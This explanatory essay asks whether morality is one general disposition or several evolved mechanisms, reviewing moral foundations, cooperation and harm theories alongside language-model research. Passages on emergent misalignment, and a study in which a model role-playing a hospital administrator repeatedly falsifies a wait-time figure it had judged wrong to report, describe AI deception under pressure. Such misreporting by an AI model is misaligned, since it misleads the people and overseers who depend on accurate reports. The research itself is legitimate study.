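# One general moral disposition or several evolved ones: the human evidence and what it implies for language models

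## What it means for morality to be one thing or several

Moral psychologists study how people tell right from wrong and why they act well or badly. They disagree about whether morality is one thing or several. Some hold that it rests on several mechanisms that evolved separately to solve different problems, such as protecting the vulnerable or standing by one's group. In the best-known version of this view, these mechanisms produce sensitivities called moral foundations. Others think that all moral judgement has a common core, which they usually take to be perceived harm. Research on conduct and personality has also found a general tendency to treat others well or badly that is reflected in many of a person's traits. The dispute now matters for language models (the systems behind chatbots) too, because their developers need to know whether a model's good behaviours tend to occur together,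 and whether its bad ones do.

Suppose a bookkeeper's firm pays a bonus for low travel costs, and she learns to push a few receipts into the next quarter, which she does for a year without anyone noticing. If a single disposition lies behind her honesty, kindness and loyalty, whatever shifted it at work should also make her crueller to junior staff, less loyal to her friends and readier to lie at home, but if these traits depend on separate mechanisms, she could go on cheating only with receipts.

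Engineers can ask almost the same question about a language model by training a finished model a little further on examples of one kind of cheating, then asking it about something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome that worries people, emergent misalignment, as narrow training that brings out misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

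### Judgement, disposition and perceived character

The word "morality" covers several objects in this debate, and each of them could turn out to be one thing or many.

To make a moral judgement is to condemn or approve of something. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, separates the normative sense of "moral" (what actually is good or bad) from the descriptive sense (what people consider good or bad), and notes that cognitive scientists have mostly studied the latter. Researchers typically give participants a short story, vary whether the character meant harm and whether harm resulted, and ask for a verdict. Theories of moral foundations primarily try to explain such verdicts, for instance why people condemn someone for eating a disapproved food when the meal seems to hurt nobody. Barrett considers it an open question what, if anything, unites judgements of wrongness.

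A moral disposition is a stable tendency to act well or badly. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) defines character slightly more broadly, as dispositions to think, feel and act morally, but conduct is the part that affects other people. To study a moral disposition, researchers have to observe what people do on many occasions, or ask them and rely on them to answer honestly.

Perceived character is how other people describe someone. According to *Moral Character*, observers readily draw sweeping conclusions about a person from a single good or bad act. In many of the experiments the chapter reviews, observers also rate their overall impression of the person on one scale from negative to positive. These ratings will fall along one dimension whatever the person is like, because the scale has only one.

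Evidence about how people make moral judgements does not settle whether their moral disposition is one thing or several. A woman might condemn other people on five unrelated grounds and be equally scrupulous, or equally careless, about all five in her own life. A man who judges everything by harm might still be honest at work and vicious at home. Similarly, the bookkeeper may know that moving receipts is wrong and do it anyway.

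This gap is easy to measure in language models because an experimenter can put the same situation to the same model twice. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, did this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana, a hospital administrator, must report the average emergency-room wait. The true average is thirty-eight minutes, but the hospital earns a bonus if the reported figure is below thirty, and Dana's job depends on that bonus. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest entry when asked in the third person which option Dana should choose. When told "You are Dana" and asked to act, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one time in five the model took the option it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure.

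Part of that gap may arise because the model reasoned in writing before giving a judgement but had to act with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes first, its actions moved back towards its judgements. The gap is also not universal. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained an assistant from the same underlying model, and only Meta's version showed it. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models called the fair option right and predicted that humans would side with loyalty, but their own decisions followed their view of what was right. So judgement sometimes predicts a model's choices quite well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that judgement and action differ more sharply when models work as autonomous agents, which is where conduct matters most.

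Even judgement is not entirely uniform. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of "moral hypocrisy" in models, meaning gaps between the abstract principles they endorse and their verdicts on concrete cases. A questionnaire about principles and a set of stories can therefore produce different results for the same model.

Descriptions of character carry a different risk. Someone who likes the bookkeeper may rate her as honest, kind and loyal after seeing evidence only of her kindness. Psychologists call this a halo. *The Nature and Structure of Correlations Among Big Five Ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) compared several raters' descriptions of the same people on five broad personality traits, and found that the halo was mainly unique to each rater. If it belonged to the person described, different raters should have agreed on it.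 Researchers have long disagreed about how large this effect is. *Substance and Artifact in the Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five* (McCrae, Jang and colleagues, 2008) notes that they have interpreted broad factors in trait ratings both as heritable components of personality and as artifacts of evaluative bias. *Moral Character* reports moderate agreement between people's ratings of their own moral traits and those from people who know them well, which suggests that observers do detect something real about character, though they probably overstate how closely its traits go together.

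The same caution applies to scores for language models. In many experiments a judge, usually another language model, grades how bad a model's answers are. That grade is closer to perceived character than to disposition, and Domingues and colleagues warn that the usual misalignment rates depend on the choice of judge, questions and cut-offs.

### Correlation, factors and general factors

Claims that traits "go together" are claims about correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across a group of people. At 1, the measures rise and fall in exact proportion, and at −1, one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. At 0, a straight line through the scores does not help predict one from the other. In a classic 1928 study discussed in *Moral Character*, Hartshorne and May found a correlation of only around 0.20 between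 children's honesty in any two situations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so children's honesty in one situation accounted for about 4% of the variation in their honesty in another.

With many measures, there are too many pairs to inspect individually. Factor analysis estimates a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain the pattern of correlations. A measure's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. A general factor is one on which every measure in the set loads. In the moral case, when all measures are scored so that high means good, every loading also has the same sign. A group factor is one on which only some of the measures load. Revelle and Wilt (2012), in *On when a factor is a general factor*, compare a general factor to the background radiation in radio astronomy, a faint signal spread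 evenly over everything one measures.

General and group factors can coexist. Revelle and Wilt give an example with nine abstract variables in three groups, and moral labels make it easier to follow. Let three measures concern honesty, three kindness and three loyalty. All nine load 0.5 on a general factor. The honesty measures also load 0.5 on a factor of their own, the kindness measures 0.4 on theirs, and the loyalty measures 0.3 on theirs. If the factors are independent of one another, the correlation between two measures is the sum of the products of their loadings on the factors they share:

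- two honesty measures: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50
- one honesty and one loyalty measure: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The general factor then accounts for about 67% of the variance (the standard measure of spread) in people's total scores. From that figure alone, morality could be described as mostly one thing. It could also be described as having parts, because honesty measures predict each other twice as well as they predict loyalty. Both descriptions of the nine measures are correct.

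None of this shows that a factor is a thing inside a person. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists tend to treat such structures as real objects when they are convenient summaries. Several unrelated causes can make traits correlate, and so can a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences the rating of each trait.

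A correlation across people also doesn't settle the bookkeeper's case. It can show that people who cheat more than average tend to be crueller than average, but not that a person who takes up cheating will become crueller. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Changing one trait and measuring the others is a better test of whether bad conduct spreads, and such experiments are much easier to run on models than on people.

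### How much a single axis can hold

Principal component analysis, a related technique, offers a simple way to express "mostly one thing" in numbers. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality* that factor analysis assumes unobserved causes produce the correlations, while a component is only a weighted sum of the measures. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, given that the squared weights must add up to 1.

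Suppose there are k measures and every pair correlates at the same value c, which is zero or positive. Rescale each measure to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. No measure deserves more weight than any other, so each gets a weight of 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum then has two parts. The measures themselves contribute 1/k each, which makes 1 in total. Each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes c/k, which makes (k − 1)c. Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

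**share = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k**

The other components split the remainder equally. The results for five measures, for example of care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity, are as follows.

| Correlation between every pair (c) | First component | Each of the other four | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 14% | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 4% | 1.9 |

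The last column of the table shows effective dimensionality, which Del Giudice defines as the number of independent, equally variable dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern. It can take any value from 1 to the number of measures. The table uses the version calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares, treated as probabilities (entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread).

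Whether morality has one axis or several is therefore a matter of degree, and no value of c marks the point at which several become one. It is easy to read too much into the correlations of 0.3 in the middle row. The five measures still behave like more than four separate dimensions, even though the first component is about three times as large as any other. In the bookkeeper example, if the relation is a straight line and someone's cheating is two standard deviations above average, the best guess for her cruelty is 0.6 standard deviations above average when c = 0.3 and 1.6 when c = 0.8.

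The percentages also need a baseline. Five unrelated measures still give a first component of 20%, because each of the five components accounts for an equal share. The first component's share also depends on how many measures there are. With c fixed at 0.3, it falls from 44% for five measures to about 31% for fifty, although nothing about the people has changed.

A large first component does not guarantee a general factor. Revelle and Wilt point out that, for positively correlated measures, its size just reflects the average correlation. If three measures of kindness and three of loyalty correlate at 0.6 within each group and not at all between groups, the first component accounts for 37% of the variance. It also accounts for 37% if all six measures correlate at 0.24, but only this second set has anything common to all six. The second component distinguishes the two sets, accounting for 37%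 of the variance in the first and 13% in the second. More elaborate methods help, though in Revelle and Wilt's simulations some widely used ones overestimated the general factor when it was weak or absent.

The same kind of difference may not show up in overall scores for language models. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight misbehaviours and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixes of them.

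### Training, activations and directions in language models

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant (post-training is the broader name for this stage), and experimenters use it to teach a model narrow bad habits.

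When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in this space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. To find one, researchers often train a probe, which is a simple classifier that separates, for example, the activations for sentences about betrayal from those for neutral sentences. The probe's weights give the direction. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes, which is called steering.

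In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tests whether morality is one thing or several in a language model by comparing separate directions for six moral foundations. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An average near 1 means the directions have collapsed into a single detector of moral content, while an average near 0 means the model keeps the foundations isolated from each other. Values in between count as integration if they show some pattern.

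These cosines look like correlations but should be interpreted by a different standard. One of the models in that study has 2,048 numbers per layer, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be well beyond chance but far too small to indicate a single shared axis. It would also describe how the model encodes sentences about morality, which is closer to judgement than to conduct. Testing whether a direction affects what the model does requires an intervention such as steering.

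## Theories of separate evolved moral mechanisms

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped because it solved a recurrent problem. Human ancestors had to keep helpless infants alive, avoid partners who took favours without returning them, and defend themselves against rival groups. Being good at one of these doesn't make someone good at the others, so several psychologists infer that people evolved separate moral mechanisms for separate problems. They disagree about which mechanisms exist and how to identify them. One critic objects that these psychologists have explained why people help each other but not why people condemn strangers.

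### Moral Foundations Theory

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field of moral psychology in the 1960s, held that virtue is ultimately one thing, justice, and that children in every culture progress towards understanding it. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, set out the best-known alternative. On the nativist view they describe, evolution built knowledge about fairness, harm and respect for authority into the human mind, so children develop these ideas even if no adult teaches them. They compared moral concerns to taste. People everywhere have the same few kinds of taste receptor, but they have invented very different cuisines to please them.

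In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) summarize the theory in four claims: nativism, cultural learning, intuitionism and pluralism. They say psychologists would have to abandon the theory if any of the four were false.

Graham and colleagues use "nativism" to mean that the mind has some moral structure before experience. They borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's image of nature writing the first draft of a book, which experience then revises. Their model case is an experiment that Mineka and Cook published in 1988. Young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, and a single viewing made them afraid of it too. A video of an adult reacting fearfully to plastic flowers had no such effect. The monkeys were born with a readiness to learn the fear, not with the fear itself. Graham and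 colleagues think that children are similarly ready to learn revenge and much less ready to learn to love their enemies, though they present this as likely, not as an experimental result.

Cultural learning revises innate moral tendencies. According to Graham and colleagues, a girl in a traditional Hindu household and a girl in a secular American household begin with the same preparation for learning about authority. The first girl often has to bow to elders, guests and gods, and by adulthood she will automatically start to bow when she meets a respected politician. The second gets no such practice and may grow up with little ability to detect rank or show respect for it.

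Intuitionism holds that people feel an act is good or bad without being aware of having weighed evidence, and that they usually reason afterwards, mostly because others may ask for a justification. Graham and colleagues accept that people sometimes deliberate about moral questions, but they think deliberation seldom produces the verdict.

The most important claim here is pluralism, which holds that if moral intuitions evolved in response to several long-standing social problems, there should be several families of them. Graham and colleagues started with the five they considered best supported at the time.

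| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Original triggers | Current triggers | Typical emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and caring for children | Suffering, distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Caring, kindness |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness |
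| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threats or challenges to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority | Forming useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Avoiding communicable diseases | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, deviant sexuality | Disgust | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

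The original triggers are the things a mechanism evolved to detect, and the current triggers are whatever sets it off now. For care, mothers who quickly noticed a child's hunger or injury raised more children to adulthood. The signs they responded to, such as a small body and a large head, also occur in seal pups and cartoon characters, so people now feel protective towards animals and drawings, even though protecting these did not help their ancestors reproduce. The gap between original and current triggers lets the theory explain many modern concerns, but it is also a weakness, because with enough imagination one can trace almost any modern concern back to one of five ancient problems.

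### What counts as a foundation

Critics complained early on that the list of five was arbitrary. In reply, Graham and colleagues proposed five criteria, modelled on those that the psychologist Paul Ekman had used to decide which emotions are basic:

1. People commonly condemn others for the relevant violations, even when the act has no consequences for themselves. If an issue never comes up in gossip, it is probably not a foundation.
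2. The reaction is fast and automatic, and it has a specific flavour, such as "cruel!" or "unfair!", as opposed to a general sense of badness.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures. It need not be universal, because a culture can suppress a foundation, as Nazi Germany did when it recast compassion as softness. Evidence from hunter-gatherers carries extra weight.
4. There is evidence of innate preparation, preferably from other primates or from children too young to have learned the concern from adults.
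5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how the trait benefited the individuals who had it.

A candidate foundation that meets all five criteria must also be distinct from those already on the list. For example, Graham and colleagues reject a separate foundation for equality because they think fairness already covers the equal division of goods.

The fourth criterion matters most, since a concern can be widespread without being innate. Graham and colleagues point out that all human societies have invented ways to carry water by applying general intelligence to a common problem, and that they might have invented turn-taking and food taboos in the same way. In 2013, their own evidence on this criterion was uneven. They had evidence from both primates and infants for care and loyalty. They considered fairness an especially clear case, but acknowledged that other researchers disputed the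 experiments on fairness in primates. They had evidence from primates but not infants for authority, and from neither for sanctity.

Sanctity is also hard to date. Graham and colleagues trace the need to avoid disease to the time when human ancestors left the trees, lived in larger groups and began to scavenge meat. But because they know of no sign of disgust in other primates, they presume that the sanctity foundation is the most recent of the five, and suggest that it may have evolved alongside religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. A response to an old problem can evolve late, but in this case it is less clear whether natural selection shaped a moral sensitivity to impurity, or whether people who already felt disgust at disease later built moral rules around it.

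Brain imaging can test more directly whether the mechanisms are separate. Graham and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Parkinson and colleagues, in which stories about sexual deviance particularly activated brain areas associated with emotion, while stories about dishonesty particularly activated areas associated with reasoning about other people's mental states. Parkinson and colleagues concluded that no single brain system is both shared by all moral judgements and specific to them. This is fair evidence against a dedicated moral organ but weaker evidence for separate moral mechanisms, because the differences could come from understanding the stories rather than judging them. For example, following a story about a lie requires thinking about what the characters believe.

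### Strong and weak modules

Graham and colleagues describe each foundation as a set of related modules. In general, a module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of input or problem. But theorists use the word in a strong and a weak sense, and much of the argument about the theory depends on which they mean.

The strong sense of "module" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features that he gave in 1983, including specialisation for one domain, speed, automatic operation and a fixed location in the brain. He came to regard encapsulation as the most essential feature, meaning that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In a typical optical illusion, for example, two lines can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them and found them equal, because the visual system does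 not use the measurement. Fodor was mainly describing perception and language, and he argued that higher thought is not modular. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) points out that he allowed for degrees of modularity and seems not to have considered any of the features strictly necessary in 1983.

An encapsulated purity module would respond only to impurity, and its output would not depend on beliefs about harm. If people read about a disgusting but harmless act and reported that it was harmful, that would be evidence against such a module.

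The weak sense drops encapsulation as a requirement and defines a module by its function. In *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* (2004), Sperber and Hirschfeld define a module as an adaptation to a range of things that presented problems or opportunities in the ancestral environment, which they call its proper domain. A module can recognise things only by their outward signs, and its actual domain is everything that shows those signs. Some birds, for instance, recognise wasps by their stripes and avoid eating them. They also avoid hover flies, which are harmless and good to eat but have evolved similar stripes. Human culture produces things that show such signs on a much larger scale. Masks, portraits and caricatures, for example, engage a mechanism that evolved to recognise real faces. The distinction between the original and current triggers of the moral foundations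 is the same one under simpler names.

Sperber and Hirschfeld also think that many modules are learning instincts, which guide the acquisition of knowledge in one domain. A learning instinct for rank could produce elaborate habits of bowing in one child and almost nothing in another. In *Modularity and relevance*, Sperber (2005) uses anatomy to argue against a narrow definition of a module. The digestive system and the stomach inside it are both modules, so biological modules do not have to resemble one prototype or work in isolation.

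Haidt, Graham and their colleague Peter Ditto say they have always meant "module" in the weak sense. They said so in a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, in reply to Kurt Gray, who argues that perceived harm is the common core of all moral judgement. Gray and his colleagues had treated the foundations as Fodor's modules, and took evidence that people see harm in purity violations as a refutation. Haidt, Graham and Ditto call this a straw man. They add that readers who dislike any talk of modules can think of each foundation as a readiness to link certain social patterns to certain emotions.

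The weaker version of the theory is more plausible biologically, but it rules out much less. Weak modules can share information, overlap in what they respond to and vary greatly with upbringing, so the fact that two kinds of moral reaction occur together is little evidence about whether they are separate. The weak version does still predict that children will learn some moral rules much more easily than others, given equal exposure, just as the monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers. If all moral rules were equally easy to learn, there would be no innate first draft of morality, and even the weak version would be false.

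### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Curry agrees that morality has several evolved parts but thinks Haidt and his colleagues chose the wrong ones. In Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, he proposes morality-as-cooperation, which defines morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. He identified these problems using game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Unlike zero-sum games, which have a winner and a loser, non-zero-sum games allow both players to come out ahead, in several mathematically distinct ways.

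Suppose that two farmers can help with each other's harvest. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. A farmer who accepts help without returning it gains 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single season, refusing to help gains more whatever the other farmer does, so both refuse and end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that after each season there is a probability w that they will meet for another, and that each stops helping for good once the other has refused. A farmer who always helps can then expect a total of 3/(1 − w), while one who refuses from the start can expect 5 + w/(1 − w). Helping is at least as good when w is 0.5 or more. Cooperation lasts here because each farmer remembers whether the other returned the favour and stops helping if not.

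In the second example, the same farmers find ten sacks of grain and will lose all of it unless they agree on how to divide it. Any division that gives each of them at least one sack leaves both better off than no agreement. They can benefit without a shared future or a memory for cheats, but they need a way to settle on one of the many possible divisions, and an equal split is an obvious choice. Curry therefore treats reciprocity and fairness as different moral domains, and someone who is careful to return favours could still drive a hard bargain.

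His review of the game-theory literature produced seven types of cooperation, and he assigns a type of morality to each.

| Type of cooperation | What it is meant to explain | Moral domain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving resources to kin | A special duty of care to family, and abhorrence of incest | Family |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Forming groups, and valuing unity and loyalty | Group |
| Social exchange | Trust, returning favours, gratitude, guilt and forgiveness | Reciprocity |
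| Settling conflicts by displays of dominance | Bravery and generosity | Heroism |
| Settling conflicts by displays of submission | Humility and deference to superiors | Deference |
| Dividing disputed resources | Fair and equitable division | Fairness |
| Recognising prior possession | Respect for property and rules against theft | Property |

The theory counts the two conflict displays as cooperation because both sides lose something in a fight. Both therefore gain if one shows its strength and the other backs down before anyone gets hurt.

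Curry's main evidence is a 2019 study of 60 societies that he published with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. The evolutionary psychologist Kurzban writes in *The evolved functions of morality* that the three researchers used a large anthropological dataset to test the prediction that people would regard the seven behaviours as morally good. Curry reports in Behavioral Scientist that people around the world consider examples of all seven morally good, and concludes that the seven are probably universal.

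This supports the claim that people widely value these kinds of cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence for seven separate mechanisms. Sixty societies could approve of bravery and of returning favours because these are useful almost everywhere and people can see that they are, as Graham and colleagues argue about carrying water. An evolved mechanism would produce agreement across cultures, but so would general intelligence applied to common problems. Approval of seven behaviours is also consistent with people using either seven processes or one to approve of them.

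### The dispute over the list

Curry's central complaint is that Haidt and his colleagues did not derive their foundations from any theory of cooperation. He notes that Haidt has openly preferred an "ad hoc" approach to a principled one, and he thinks the results show it. In his view, the list of five leaves out four of the best-established types of evolved cooperation:

- Kin altruism has no foundation of its own. Care may have originated in looking after offspring, but the theory now applies it to anyone who suffers, and it treats the family as just another group.
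- Reciprocal altruism disappears into fairness, which Curry regards as the solution to a different problem.
- Competitive altruism, meaning costly displays of status such as bravery or generosity, is missing.
- So is respect for property.

Curry also argues that two of the five foundations, care and purity, do not belong in the theory. In his view, care is too general, since people look after relatives, friends and strangers for different evolutionary reasons. Purity is about avoiding germs, which is no more a form of cooperation than avoiding predators is. The objection to purity has some force against Haidt in particular, because Haidt defines moral systems as things that work together to regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. Under that definition, treating disease avoidance as a moral foundation needs further argument. Curry also objects that questionnaire data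 fit the five-part structure poorly.

Graham and colleagues had already addressed several of these points in their 2013 chapter, before Curry's critique appeared. They never claimed that their list was complete, and they predicted that it would have to change. From 2007 they offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could show that a foundation was missing or superfluous. Nobody won the full prize, but the anthropologist Polly Wiessner received half of it for proposing ownership. She had noted that property issues arise everywhere, including among the !Kung, whom she studies. Graham and colleagues judged ownership a good candidate, along with liberty and efficiency. They compared listing the foundations to counting planets, where everyone accepts the bright ones but astronomers argue about the distant icy bodies.

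Graham and colleagues would also reject the charge that their list has no theory behind it. They matched each foundation to an existing evolutionary theory so that they could not make up stories to suit themselves. They cite kin selection for care and describe fairness as largely an elaboration of reciprocal altruism. The theory therefore includes kin and reciprocal altruism as explanations, even though neither has a foundation named after it. Curry also writes that the theory's proponents accept that their original list was "arbitrary". In the 2013 chapter, though, Graham and colleagues use that word to describe what critics say, and concede only that explicit criteria would be helpful.

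The remaining disagreement is about method. Curry wants a theory that predicts the list, so that researchers know where to look for the next item. Graham and colleagues doubt that evolution produces anything so orderly. They quote the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who see no principled reason why the mind should have a parsimonious design, and they would rather revise the list by going back and forth between theory and measurement. Curry has the stronger argument where the two theories differ about what people moralise, because his makes predictions in advance that could turn out to be wrong. But his own list is provisional, since he arrived at it by reviewing a literature and says that there are "at least" seven types. Game theory can show that two problems are different without showing that natural selection built a different mechanism for each. For example, one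 mechanism for detecting people who take more than they are due might serve for favours, grain and property.

### Helping and condemning

Kurzban makes an objection that applies to both theories. He begins with a woman in Iran who received 74 lashes in January 2024 for failing to cover her hair in public. He thinks an evolutionary theory of morality mainly has to explain why anyone wanted her punished. The people who did were not looking after a child, returning a favour or avoiding an infection, and her uncovered hair did not harm them.

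Kurzban accepts most of what Haidt and Curry say about helping. Kin selection explains why people make sacrifices for relatives, and the risk of disease explains disgust. But he objects when theorists use an explanation of people's own behaviour to explain how they judge other people's. His example is a story that Haidt made famous, in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have consensual sex once and enjoy it. Many readers call this wrong but cannot say why. Inbreeding is genetically harmful, which explains why people feel disgust at the thought of sex with their own siblings, but not why they should care what Julie and Mark do, since an onlooker loses nothing when a rival chooses a bad mate.

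He compares the foundations to a theory of language by an anthropologist who has noticed that some cultures talk mostly about the wind and others about money. Even an accurate list of what cultures moralise does not explain what condemnation is for, just as a list of topics does not explain what language is for.

Kurzban thinks a good explanation of moral judgement has to account for a few well-documented facts. When people judge an act wrong, they usually want someone to punish it. They also tend to find a victim, even for blasphemy. Most importantly, they don't judge by consequences alone. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people think it permissible to switch the trolley to a side track where it will kill one person, but not to push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although both actions kill one person and save five. Kurzban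 argues that if moral judgement existed to produce the best outcomes for everyone, people would approve of both.

The argument is sound against a theory that moral judgement serves the general welfare, but it is not clear that Curry holds such a theory. The farmers help each other because each does better that way, and they do it by following a rule about favours. Someone who follows many such rules could easily balk at pushing a man off a bridge. It is harder for Curry to explain why bystanders enforce the rules.

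Kurzban and Peter DeScioli propose that condemnation evolved for choosing sides. Suppose the bookkeeper's colleague accuses her of moving receipts, and ten other people in the office have to decide whom to support. If everyone sides with a friend, they may well split five against five, and an evenly matched fight is long and damaging for all of them. If everyone supports the more powerful party, the fight ends quickly, but that party can then exploit the rest. If they have already agreed that whoever falsifies accounts is in the wrong, all ten can side against her and none of them ends up on the losing side. The content of the rule hardly matters, as long as everyone knows it, which would explain why people have moralised things as different as murder, dancing and lending at interest. The proposal would also explain why punishments can be so extreme, because a demand for punishment would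 mainly signal which side someone is on.

On this view, loyalty is close to the opposite of moral judgement. The brother of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", disloyally turned him in because he judged Kaczynski's actions to be wrong. Friends value loyalty in each other, but a bystander who sides with a friend whatever the friend has done is not using moral judgement to choose a side.

Kurzban has found a real gap in how Graham and colleagues explain condemnation. Their first criterion requires condemnation, and they suggest that once humans could share goals, their ability to recognise norms grew into a passion for enforcing them. But this explains norm enforcement in general, not for care, loyalty or any other single foundation, and the evolutionary theories they cite for the separate foundations mostly explain how people benefit from their own conduct.

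One difficulty for Kurzban's proposal is that societies everywhere approve of helping family and returning favours, which is surprising if almost any rule would do. He suggests that cultures gradually discard rules that do too much damage, and he could add that approving of generosity is different from condemning its absence. He also allows that side-taking might be the wrong explanation. Even so, his objection makes it possible that people have several evolved reasons for treating others well but a single evolved capacity for condemning those who break a rule, whatever the rule is about.

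### What the theories imply about differences between people

These theories are mainly about what humans have in common. An account of why people evolved to value loyalty does not explain why some people are more loyal than others.

Graham and colleagues say that nobody can measure a moral foundation directly, because experience has already changed people's innate moral tendencies by the time they answer questionnaires. When the researchers describe someone as scoring high on authority, they mean that the person's morality relies heavily on virtues and concepts related to authority. They attribute such differences to a combination of biology, culture and individual experience. Two siblings with different temperaments can grow up in the same home and come to hold different moral and political views.

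They do report patterns across individuals, especially in politics. The table gives average correlations, across twelve regions of the world, between how conservative people say they are and how strongly they endorse each foundation.

| Foundation | Average correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|
| Care | −0.20 |
| Fairness | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.48 |
| Sanctity | 0.49 |

Since the signs differ, conservatives and liberals do not differ only in how much they care about morality as a whole. But these figures don't directly show how the five scores correlate with one another. People who score above average on care could also tend to score above average on sanctity, even though the two are related to politics in opposite ways.

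Personality research that Graham and colleagues cite shows a similar division within agreeableness, a broad trait that looks like general niceness. Hirsh and colleagues (2010) split it into compassion and politeness. More compassionate people gave more weight to care and fairness, while more polite people gave more weight to authority.

These results are about what people endorse. Graham and colleagues leave the relation between moral judgement and moral behaviour to future research, and admit that virtues had been central to their theory but not yet to their practice. The theory therefore makes no specific prediction about whether a bookkeeper who starts to cheat will also become crueller. It also does not predict that moral traits are uncorrelated across people. Graham and colleagues require each foundation to be distinct from the others, but two sensitivities can have different triggers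 and produce different emotions while still tending to be strong or weak together in the same person.

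## Proposals for a single core of moral judgement

Other psychologists agree that people moralise many different things but doubt that each kind of concern needs its own mechanism. According to the best-known theory of this sort, Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's dyadic morality, an act seems wrong to the extent that it seems to harm someone. Another group of researchers gives fairness the central role.

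### Perceived harm

"Dyadic" refers to a pair of minds, an agent who acts on purpose and a patient who suffers the result. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) made the boldest version of the claim, proposing that people understand all moral transgressions as interpersonal harm, even purity violations that seem to hurt nobody. Schein and Gray later admitted that these early claims went beyond the evidence, and they revised the theory.

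In the revised version, harm has three elements: an intentional agent, a vulnerable patient, and damage the agent does to the patient. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes injuries with no agent, such as those from a fall on the stairs. It is also much broader, because the patient can be anything people regard as vulnerable, including an animal, a soul or a country. For example, the anthropologist Richard Shweder reported that Brahmans in India think it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. The meal seems harmless to an outsider, but the Brahmans believe that the son must keep to a vegetarian diet to purify his father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken condemns his father's soul to eternal suffering.

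Schein and Gray think that people judge acts by comparing them with this template, much as they classify animals. A robin seems a better example of a bird than an ostrich does, and a chief executive who hits a two-year-old seems a better example of harm than a toddler who squashes an ant. On this view, harm and wrongness are both matters of degree. To test this, they asked people to classify acts as quickly as possible. People took about 600 milliseconds to call murder and rape harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. The acts followed a matching order when people classified them as immoral, even after the researchers controlled for how negative each act seemed in general.

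Schein and Gray say that moral condemnation involves a broken norm and a bad feeling as well as harm. Someone who spits in his own soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few of them would call him immoral. Schein and Gray think this is because he has no victim. So their revised theory has a single template with three ingredients, and harm is the one that separates moral violations from other bad behaviour.

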